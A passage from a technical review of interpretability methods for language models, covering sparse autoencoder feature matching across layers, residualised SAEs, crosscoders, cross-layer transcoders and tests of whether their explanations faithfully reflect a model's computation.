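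Matching gets harder as the layers get further apart. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, therefore compare the contexts in which features are active instead of their directions. They take the tokens that activate each feature most, look up the model's activations for all these tokens at one common layer, and calculate how far one set of points would have to move to coincide with the other. A language model then judged whether matched features had similar meanings:

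| Layers matched | By context | By cosine similarity (Laptev and colleagues) | By one-to-one pairing (Balagansky and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17% | 12% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 35% | 8% | 8% |

The advantage on Gemma may be partly due to the set-up. The Gemma SAEs read MLP outputs, which contain only what one layer adds, so there is less reason for directions to carry over than in GPT-2's residual stream. The judge also used descriptions based on each feature's most activating tokens, which is close to what the new method compares. When Cao, Do and Thai substituted matched features into Gemma, the model's loss differed by less than 0.001 between methods.

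A match may also be missing because SAE training is partly random, which is why Lindsey and colleagues expect it to be difficult to group features after training.

### One dictionary for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream at all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. This avoids having to match features across layers, because every feature has the same index and direction throughout the model. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

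Most features were active at several layers across ten million tokens, but usually at only one layer on any single token. For example, a feature might be active at layer 4 on one token and at layer 9 on another. For a typical feature, the variance in the layers where it was active on a single token was only 1% to 10% of the variance across all tokens.

Lawson and colleagues attribute this partly to changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer. They translated each layer's activations into a form closer to the last layer's before passing them to the SAE, but the overall pattern remained. A shared dictionary solves the numbering problem, but it can't match a feature across layers if the feature's direction changes. Crosscoders allow for such changes by giving each feature a separate direction at each layer.

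### Training later dictionaries on what is new

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep a dictionary for each layer but change what the later ones learn. They select several layers and fit an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, from each selected layer to the next:

$$h_{m+1} \approx A_m h_m + c_m .$$

The SAE for the later layer trains only on the part that the map fails to predict,

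$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m).$$

To reconstruct the full activation, they apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the later SAE's output:

$$\hat h_{m+1} = A_m \hat h_m + c_m + \hat r_{m+1}.$$

In the 13-feature example, the map would carry features 1 and 2 forward, so later dictionaries wouldn't need them. Feature 3 would still be new at layer $L+2$, because an affine map can't calculate whether two features are both active. Suppose features 1 and 2 are independent and each is active on 5% of tokens. The remainder after the best affine prediction is then close to feature 3 itself, at about 0.90 when both are active, −0.05 when only one is, and almost 0 when neither is.

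At layer $L+3$, feature 3 doubles from 1 to 2, and an affine map can predict doubling exactly. The total then falls from 13 features to three, but the dictionaries don't show that layer $L+3$ contributed half of feature 3's final value. Residualised SAEs can remove duplicates without revealing that two layers jointly computed a feature.

Poduval and colleagues compared residualised and ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B and at four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B. The ranges cover different numbers of active features for Pythia and different layer spacings for Gemma:

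| Measure | Ordinary | Residualised |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: variance explained | 82–90% | 78–86% |
| Gemma: rise in loss when SAEs replace all selected layers | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |
| Gemma: accuracy of a probe that uses one feature | 78.6% | 84.0% |

The residualised SAEs reconstructed less of the raw activations in Pythia but could preserve the model's predictions better. With 320 active features per layer and undisturbed inputs to each SAE, replacing Pythia's four layers gave a loss of 2.40, the best result in the comparison, against 2.26 for the original model. Poduval and colleagues conclude that residualised SAEs devote more of their capacity to what the model's later computation uses.

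A simpler cause may also contribute. Through the chain of maps, a residualised reconstruction draws on the active features of all earlier selected layers as well as its own. With 160 active features per layer, the fourth layer's reconstruction can use up to 640, while an ordinary SAE has only its own 160. The damage to Gemma was still large. Even a rise in loss of 0.74 cuts the probability of the correct token to about 48% of its original value, on a geometric average.

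Ordinary SAEs did better in some tests. They preserved Pythia's predictions better when the replacements fed into one another and very few features were active. They also scored higher in all eight Pythia tests of removing a misleading association from a classifier without harming its real task.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

A more basic objection applies even to a single layer. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that decomposing activations in isolation probably finds features of the activations, which may not be the features the model uses in its computations.

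Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles by adding a colour vector and a shape vector, which are at right angles and each have length 1. Separate "red" and "square" features reconstruct a red square with an activation of 1 each, a total of 2. A single "red square" feature reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The SAE's sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the combined feature, even if the next layer uses colour and shape separately.

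The post also describes an MLP that uses ten neurons to approximate $x^2$. The output depends on only one direction in the space of the ten neurons' activations, and researchers can't identify that direction from the activations alone. They can find it from the output weights, which determine how the network uses the neurons. Decompilers rely on similar evidence when they infer a value's type from the instructions that use it, but an SAE trained on one layer has only the activations.

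Structure in the activations can also come from the text instead of the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports evidence of this. The metrics test how well a written explanation of a feature matches when the feature is active, and they give similar scores for trained and random transformers. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so a good score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute.

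Deleting features gives more direct evidence about what a model uses. Cho and colleagues removed features for single words at 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. Removal significantly lowered the model's score for the word at 178 of these layers. But they selected features whose directions were close to the word's embedding, which made an effect on that word more likely. The results also depended on the type of SAE, even on the same base model. With one type, LlamaScope, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. The choice of SAE should matter less if SAEs simply recovered the model's own features.

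Commenters on the Apollo post say that researchers can test a feature by changing it and checking the output. They also argue that knowing a model represents "red" and "square" is valuable even if an SAE combines them, because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together account for the effect of "red". The authors respond that the same defence would justify studying raw neurons, which describe the activations with no error. They say that the entire purpose of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from its later computation. They also agree that their argument is not conclusive.

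*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that interventions can mislead too. Suppose one coordinate is −1 or 1 depending on a property, but no later computation uses it. A second coordinate can affect the output, but is always 0 without intervention. Replacing the component of the activation $(-1, 0)$ along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ with that of $(1, 0)$ gives $(0, 1)$. This changes the output, although the model doesn't normally pass the property through the second coordinate. A successful intervention therefore shows that a direction *can* control the output, but not that the model normally uses it.

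### Finding and steering a concept at one layer

An SAE trained on one layer is often enough for steering. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened one SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer. The researchers didn't need to know which layers had produced the feature or whether the model normally divided the concept in the same way. A single-layer SAE is also enough for finding a concept that a researcher hadn't thought to look for, or for giving a monitor readable inputs, as long as the researcher tests the result on the task itself.

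Removing a concept is less reliable when several layers build it. In the 13-feature example, deleting feature 3 after layer $L+2$ doesn't stop layer $L+3$ from computing its own share from features 1 and 2, so the feature returns at half strength. Deleting it after $L+3$ removes it completely, but separate SAEs don't show which layer is the last to contribute. Laptev and colleagues steer matched features at several layers together, and report that this can work better than steering a single feature.

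## Dictionaries that span layers: crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder replaces the separate SAEs with one dictionary for all layers, in which each feature has a single activation but a different direction at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024, in a note they described as preliminary.

### How a crosscoder works

If $x_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, a crosscoder computes its feature activations from all layers together and reconstructs each layer with a separate decoder:

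$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\mathrm{enc}}^l\, x_l + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^l\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^l .$$

Training minimises

$$\sum_l \lVert x_l - \hat{x}_l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_l \lVert w_i^l \rVert ,$$

where $w_i^l$ is the direction of feature $i$ at layer $l$. The length of $w_i^l$ shows how strongly the feature is present there. The penalty adds up these lengths, so a feature with length 1 at four layers costs four times as much as a feature with length 1 at one layer. Lindsey and colleagues also considered joining the four directions into one long vector, whose length is only $\sqrt{4} = 2$. They chose the sum partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs.

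In the 13-feature example, the feature that two MLPs build up would ideally be a single crosscoder feature, with lengths in the ratio 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 over the five layers.

This basic version is *acausal*, because a feature that helps reconstruct layer 3 may get its activation from layer 10. It can describe what the layers have in common but not which layer caused what. In a *weakly causal* crosscoder, each feature reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. In a *strictly causal* one, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are strictly causal.

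### Early results and feature drift

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But each crosscoder feature has weights at every layer, so it takes 18 times as much compute to train as an SAE feature. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

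That loss penalizes a feature at every layer where it appears. When each active feature was counted only once for the whole model, the crosscoder had a large advantage. The researchers also tried limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed steadily with the width of the window, and no width gave an especially good balance between performance and the resources required.

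Most features were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, often so gradually that they were present in most of the model. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would produce, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature stayed strong. Similarly, a compiled program may move a variable from one register to another partway through a function. Data-flow analysis can still follow the value, but a tool that tracked only the first register would lose it.

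MLPs may cause some of the drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. Some features were present only in the residual stream, some only in the output, and some in both. For features in both, the direction in the residual stream was only weakly related to the direction in the output. The MLP seems to relay many features along a new direction without really changing them.

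Lindsey and colleagues point out that gradual growth over several layers could come from either cross-layer superposition or amplification. A crosscoder trained on the residual stream doesn't settle which of the two is responsible, and neither do separate SAEs.

### How many layers a feature depends on

In May 2026, Demou and colleagues tested whether crosscoder features really depend on several layers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight points in the middle layers of four language models. They then measured how evenly each feature was spread over the eight layers in two ways. *Norm coherence* uses the decoder lengths:

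$$c_i^{\mathrm{n}} = \frac{\sum_l \lVert w_i^l \rVert}{\max_l \lVert w_i^l \rVert}.$$

*Functional coherence* uses the effect of hiding a layer from the crosscoder:

$$c_i^{\mathrm{f}} = \frac{\sum_l S_i^l}{\max_l S_i^l}, \qquad S_i^l = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(x \text{ with layer } l \text{ set to zero})}{z_i(x)}\right| .$$

Norm coherence and functional coherence both range from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to 8, when all layers count equally. For example, a feature whose decoder has length 1 at every layer has a norm coherence of 8. If hiding layer 4 changes that feature's activation by 100% and hiding any other layer changes it by 15%, its functional coherence is only $(1 + 7 \times 0.15)/1 = 2.05$.

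For the crosscoder trained on Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 and average functional coherence was about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that a typical feature uses information from two layers, but an average of 2 could also mean one important layer and seven minor ones, as in the example. Either way, a long decoder vector at a layer is poor evidence that the feature's activation depends on that layer.

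Their improved version, the fmxcoder, changes two things. The first is *tensor factorisation*. An ordinary crosscoder learns a separate weight $E_{jil}$ for each coordinate $j$ of the activation, feature $i$ and layer $l$, so nothing ties a feature's weights at layer 3 to its weights at layer 4. The fmxcoder calculates them as

$$E_{jil} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j B_i C_l),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Each coordinate, feature and layer has one small matrix. Because all features share $C_l$, a change to one feature's weights at a layer also affects the others.

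The second change is *layer masking*. During training, the fmxcoder sets each layer's input to zero with probability $p$, independently for each token, but still has to reconstruct all the original activations. With $p = 0.05$ and eight layers, at least one layer is masked for about 34% of tokens. A feature that reads only one layer can't activate when that layer is masked, while one that reads several usually still can.

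The table gives the learned features' average F1 scores on six classification tasks:

| Model | Separate SAEs | Crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both kinds of fmxcoder also cut the crosscoder's reconstruction error by roughly 25% to 50%. On Gemma, separate SAEs still reconstructed the activations best.

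Only the masked version raised functional coherence, roughly doubling it on Pythia-410M. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma, features with high functional coherence included ones for US states and cities, and for verbs of advocacy such as "lobbying" and "pleaded". The features with the lowest coherence responded to digits or closing brackets. GPT-4o-mini judged that 1,195 to 3,319 features per model had a shared meaning, compared with 128 to 405 for the ordinary crosscoders.

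But masking would raise functional coherence even if it found no new cross-layer features, because training hides layers at random and the measure checks what happens when a layer is hidden. Suppose layer 3 computes "US state" and the residual stream carries it unchanged to layer 10. A crosscoder can read it at any one of those layers without losing information. Masking rewards the crosscoder for reading it at all of them as a backup, although only layer 3 computed it. The measure would then show redundancy in the crosscoder's encoder, not joint computation in the model.

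The factorised version without masking supports this concern. It scored 5 to 9 points higher on classification than the masked version and reconstructed the activations slightly better, but its functional coherence was no higher than an ordinary crosscoder's. The judge compared only the masked version with the ordinary crosscoder, so its counts don't show whether factorisation or masking produced the more meaningful features. To find features that several layers build together, researchers would need to intervene on what each layer adds. Demou and colleagues' results are better evidence for factorisation than for masking, though they come from one training run per version of each model.

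### Cross-layer transcoders and replacement models

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using sparse features. A per-layer transcoder does this for one MLP, while a CLT's features can write to many. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define a CLT by

$$a^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^l\, x^l\big), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'} .$$

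Here $x^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $\hat{y}^l$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP, and JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. A feature at layer 3 reads only from layer 3 but can contribute to the MLP outputs at layer 3 and every later layer. If two MLPs together compute a feature from inputs already present at the first, one CLT feature can represent the whole operation.

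Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the CLT's predictions gives a *replacement model*, whose MLP steps consist of features. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original answered wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher.

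To study a single prompt, the researchers add the CLT's errors back in and fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values. This *local* replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but only because of those corrections. Its *attribution graph* has nodes for the input tokens, active features, errors and possible output tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

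$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of all the direct linear paths between them. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

CLTs shorten the paths through these graphs. In an example about capital cities, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 links with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. CLTs can also explain more of the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features, not error nodes. In another example, it was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders.

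Later comparisons found smaller differences. After researchers from five organisations repeated and extended the work, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reported that CLTs generally outperformed per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, though not dramatically. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found the two very similar as replacements for the MLPs of an image model. Both worked well when they replaced only late layers and degraded when they replaced every layer at every position.

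A replacement model can match the original's outputs while working differently, so Ameisen and colleagues removed features and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short-range effects than for long chains.

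Removing one CLT feature at a time may show little. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most single removals had no effect in CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, because the features were redundant.

The graphs also leave out the essential step in an induction head, because the researchers fix the attention patterns. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces", since a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general.

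### A two-step calculation that becomes one step

A CLT shortens paths partly by merging repeated copies of a feature. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, `Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:`, the per-layer graph has a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the CLT's graph has Copenhagen features only at layer 1. Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforce each other in the per-layer graph, but not in the CLT's. If they do so in the original model, the CLT has left out part of the model's computation.

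*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a network whose steps are known. The network computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is $1$ (true) or $-1$ (false), and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

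The second layer has one neuron, which gives the answer:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

The sum $e + f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and 0 otherwise. The sum $g + h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$.

| Input $(a,b,c,d)$ | $e+f$ | $g+h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,-1,1,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,1,-1,-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 possible features per layer on all 16 inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but in effect it had learned a lookup table, with eight features used in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each responded to one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four responded to cases where one of the XORs is false.

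The answer can be written in one step like this:

$$i = \sum_{s,t = \pm 1} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big).$$

For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the term with $s = t = 1$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 + 2 - 3) = 1$ and the other three are 0. If only one pair differs, no term gets above $2 - 3 = -1$ before the ReLU, so the sum is 0. The formula is right for all 16 inputs without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

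If we set $e$ through $h$ to zero before the second layer reads them, the network always outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, but the one-step version still predicts 1 for $(1,-1,1,-1)$ because it reads only the original inputs. This intervention can also distinguish a chain of steps from cross-layer superposition. If two layers each contributed half of a feature from the same earlier inputs, hiding the first layer's output from the second would leave the total unchanged.

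Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, and they kept both steps, because a second-layer transcoder has to produce that layer's output from its input. The CLT's account is more like the output of DREAM, a decompiler that removes every goto but produces code that is further from the original source.

### Why an extra decoder costs little

Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the usual sparsity penalty for CLTs,

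$$\lambda \sum_l \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^l \rVert\, a_i^l\big),$$

in which $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^l$ joins all of a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector. Suppose a feature has activation 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to one layer. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a second layer, the joint length is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Two separate features would have a total length of 2. With $c = 1$, the penalties are:

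| Way of writing to two layers | Penalty, as a multiple of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Two features, one decoder each | $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$ |
| One feature, lengths added | $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$ |
| One feature, joint length | $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$ |

The sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at once. Once a feature is active in the first layer, using it to write the second layer's output adds less to the penalty than activating another feature there. A shortcut usually needs more features in total, because it has to cover combinations of inputs separately, but each input may need only one of them to be active, like a single entry in a lookup table.

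Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths for each layer separately, as crosscoders do. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. This may be partly because the tanh levels off and still gives one feature a smaller penalty than two (middle row of the table). Limiting each feature to the next few layers would rule out the longest shortcuts, but would also split features that really span more layers.

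Some CLTs replace the sparsity penalty with TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Extra decoders then don't count against sparsity.

### Evidence from language models

If the incentive matters in practice, CLTs should rely heavily on early layers. In Lange and colleagues' CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained with the same combined loss had similar numbers of active features at every layer, so the difference doesn't come from the activations alone.

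The researchers also used existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B to measure how much each layer's features contributed to the predicted token. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers. But even a faithful CLT would favour early layers to some extent. If a feature appears at layer 1 and persists, the CLT should attribute it to layer 1 instead of repeating it at every layer.

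A larger CLT shows a milder pattern. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLT for Qwen3-8B whose 360 active features per token could be distributed freely over 36 layers. An even split would give each layer ten. Layer 3 received 13.8, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received 0.9. The peak was 14.4 at layer 16, one of the hardest layers to reconstruct. The early layers' share fits the shortcut argument, but the active features clearly weren't all concentrated there. The CLT's average replacement score of 0.62 was the highest of the four CLT designs tested, but it means that about 38% of the influence on the output still began at error nodes.

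The choice of transcoder can also change the explanation of a single prediction. Gemma-2-2B correctly continues the MIT licence with "sell" after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The CLT's graph connects the prediction mostly to features in the first two layers that detect particular tokens or are almost always active, which suggests that the model has memorised the text. The per-layer graph includes a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening this kind of feature changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. In a separate test, the feature was active on 11 of 20 prompts with such lists and on none of the 20 controls. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart of it in the CLT.

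Like other interventions, the steering doesn't establish whether the model normally uses this feature for the licence. The researchers also accept that the per-layer transcoders might have added a step that the model doesn't perform.

Per-layer transcoders can misrepresent the computation they are trained to imitate. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a function that takes the absolute value of each entry in a vector. When one vector, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it. One feature for the whole vector is sparser than three separate ones, but the original function has no such feature. The transcoder and the function therefore have different Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes when each input entry changes slightly. Changing one of the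 first three entries affects only the matching output in the original function, but the special feature makes it affect all three. Penalising this difference during training removed the feature.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) applied a similar check to trained language models. Across 13 published transcoders, many features were nearly copies of single neurons, and these features made up roughly half of all feature activations in late layers. They reappeared in transcoders trained with different random starting values and accounted for most of the match with the original MLP's Jacobian. The other features were less stable and matched the Jacobian poorly. A feature that two layers build together can't be a copy of one neuron, so it would belong to this less reliable group.

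### Objections to the Boolean test

One commenter on Lange and colleagues' work wanted to see inputs that the CLT gets wrong, and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The one-step formula fails outside the original 16 inputs. For $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the network computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, while every term of the formula is 0. The trained CLT may have different weights, but one could test it in a similar way.

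Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication. The difference matters for interpretability if someone wants to change or monitor an intermediate result.

Another commenter pointed out that a single layer could compute the whole Boolean expression, and asked whether a one-layer description was a problem. Lange answered that such a description can reproduce the outputs but can't be faithful to a network that has two separate steps. Lange's answer is the stronger argument here, because the intervention on $e$ to $h$ directly supports it. The commenter also thought the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. That objection is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows the correct circuit and the example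 covers a single piece of text.

The same uncertainty affects questions that take two facts to answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B activates "Texas" features as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin", but also found paths directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". In a CLT's graph, a direct path could be a shortcut that the model uses or a chain that the CLT has collapsed into one step.

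### Testing how features interact

An attribution graph may contain millions of connections before pruning, many of them weak. One alternative is to train the CLT so that each feature can depend on only a few earlier ones. If $V$ contains the direct weights from earlier features to later ones, training also learns a mask $M$ of zeros and ones. The later features then receive

$$(M \odot V)\, a_{\text{earlier}},$$

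where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The mask is the same for every prompt, so a missing connection is a prediction about all inputs. Researchers can test it by changing the earlier feature and checking whether the later one stays the same.

In a preliminary experiment on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, reconstruction improved as the number of connections per feature increased. Many features and connections made sense to a reader, but the version examined most closely still had about 100 connections per feature. Many features never became active, and the network still needed the original model's attention patterns. The design also did not restrict connections from the initial embeddings, so it would allow a shortcut from the input to a late feature. This form of sparsity would therefore not prevent the failure in the Boolean test.

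*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses *compact proofs* to measure what a list of features leaves out. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves exactly how large its loss is, but takes the most computation. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a useful upper bound with less. For a crosscoder with feature activations $u$, the error at layer $l$ satisfies

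$$\varepsilon^l \le K^l \varepsilon^{l-1} + \big\lVert f^l(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l-1} u) - W_{\mathrm{dec}}^l u \big\rVert .$$

Here $f^l$ is the whole operation from one layer to the next, and $K^l$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify an error. The last term compares the result of applying $f^l$ to the reconstructed features with the crosscoder's reconstruction at the next layer.

Part of that last term comes from features that contribute to the same neuron. For example, if a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one feature and $-2$ from another, it outputs 1, but an explanation that keeps only the larger contribution gives 3. The paper measures this interaction as the size of the smaller contribution times how strongly the neuron affects the layer's output.

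In a crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. Penalizing interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. When the researchers kept only the largest feature at each neuron of the second layer, the crosscoder with a moderate penalty preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder.

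The penalty changes only the crosscoder, not the model. A crosscoder with fewer interactions may have found better units, or it may have combined features that often occur together into one, as an SAE does when it learns a "red square" feature. The language model judged the features about as easy to interpret as before, which doesn't show which explanation is right.

The proofs give an informative bound for a single MLP layer, but the bound for a whole model is still too loose to constrain its loss, because errors can grow at every layer. If each layer could double an error, ten layers could multiply it by about 1,000. The interaction measure also covers only MLPs so far, although computations that span layers often depend on attention too.
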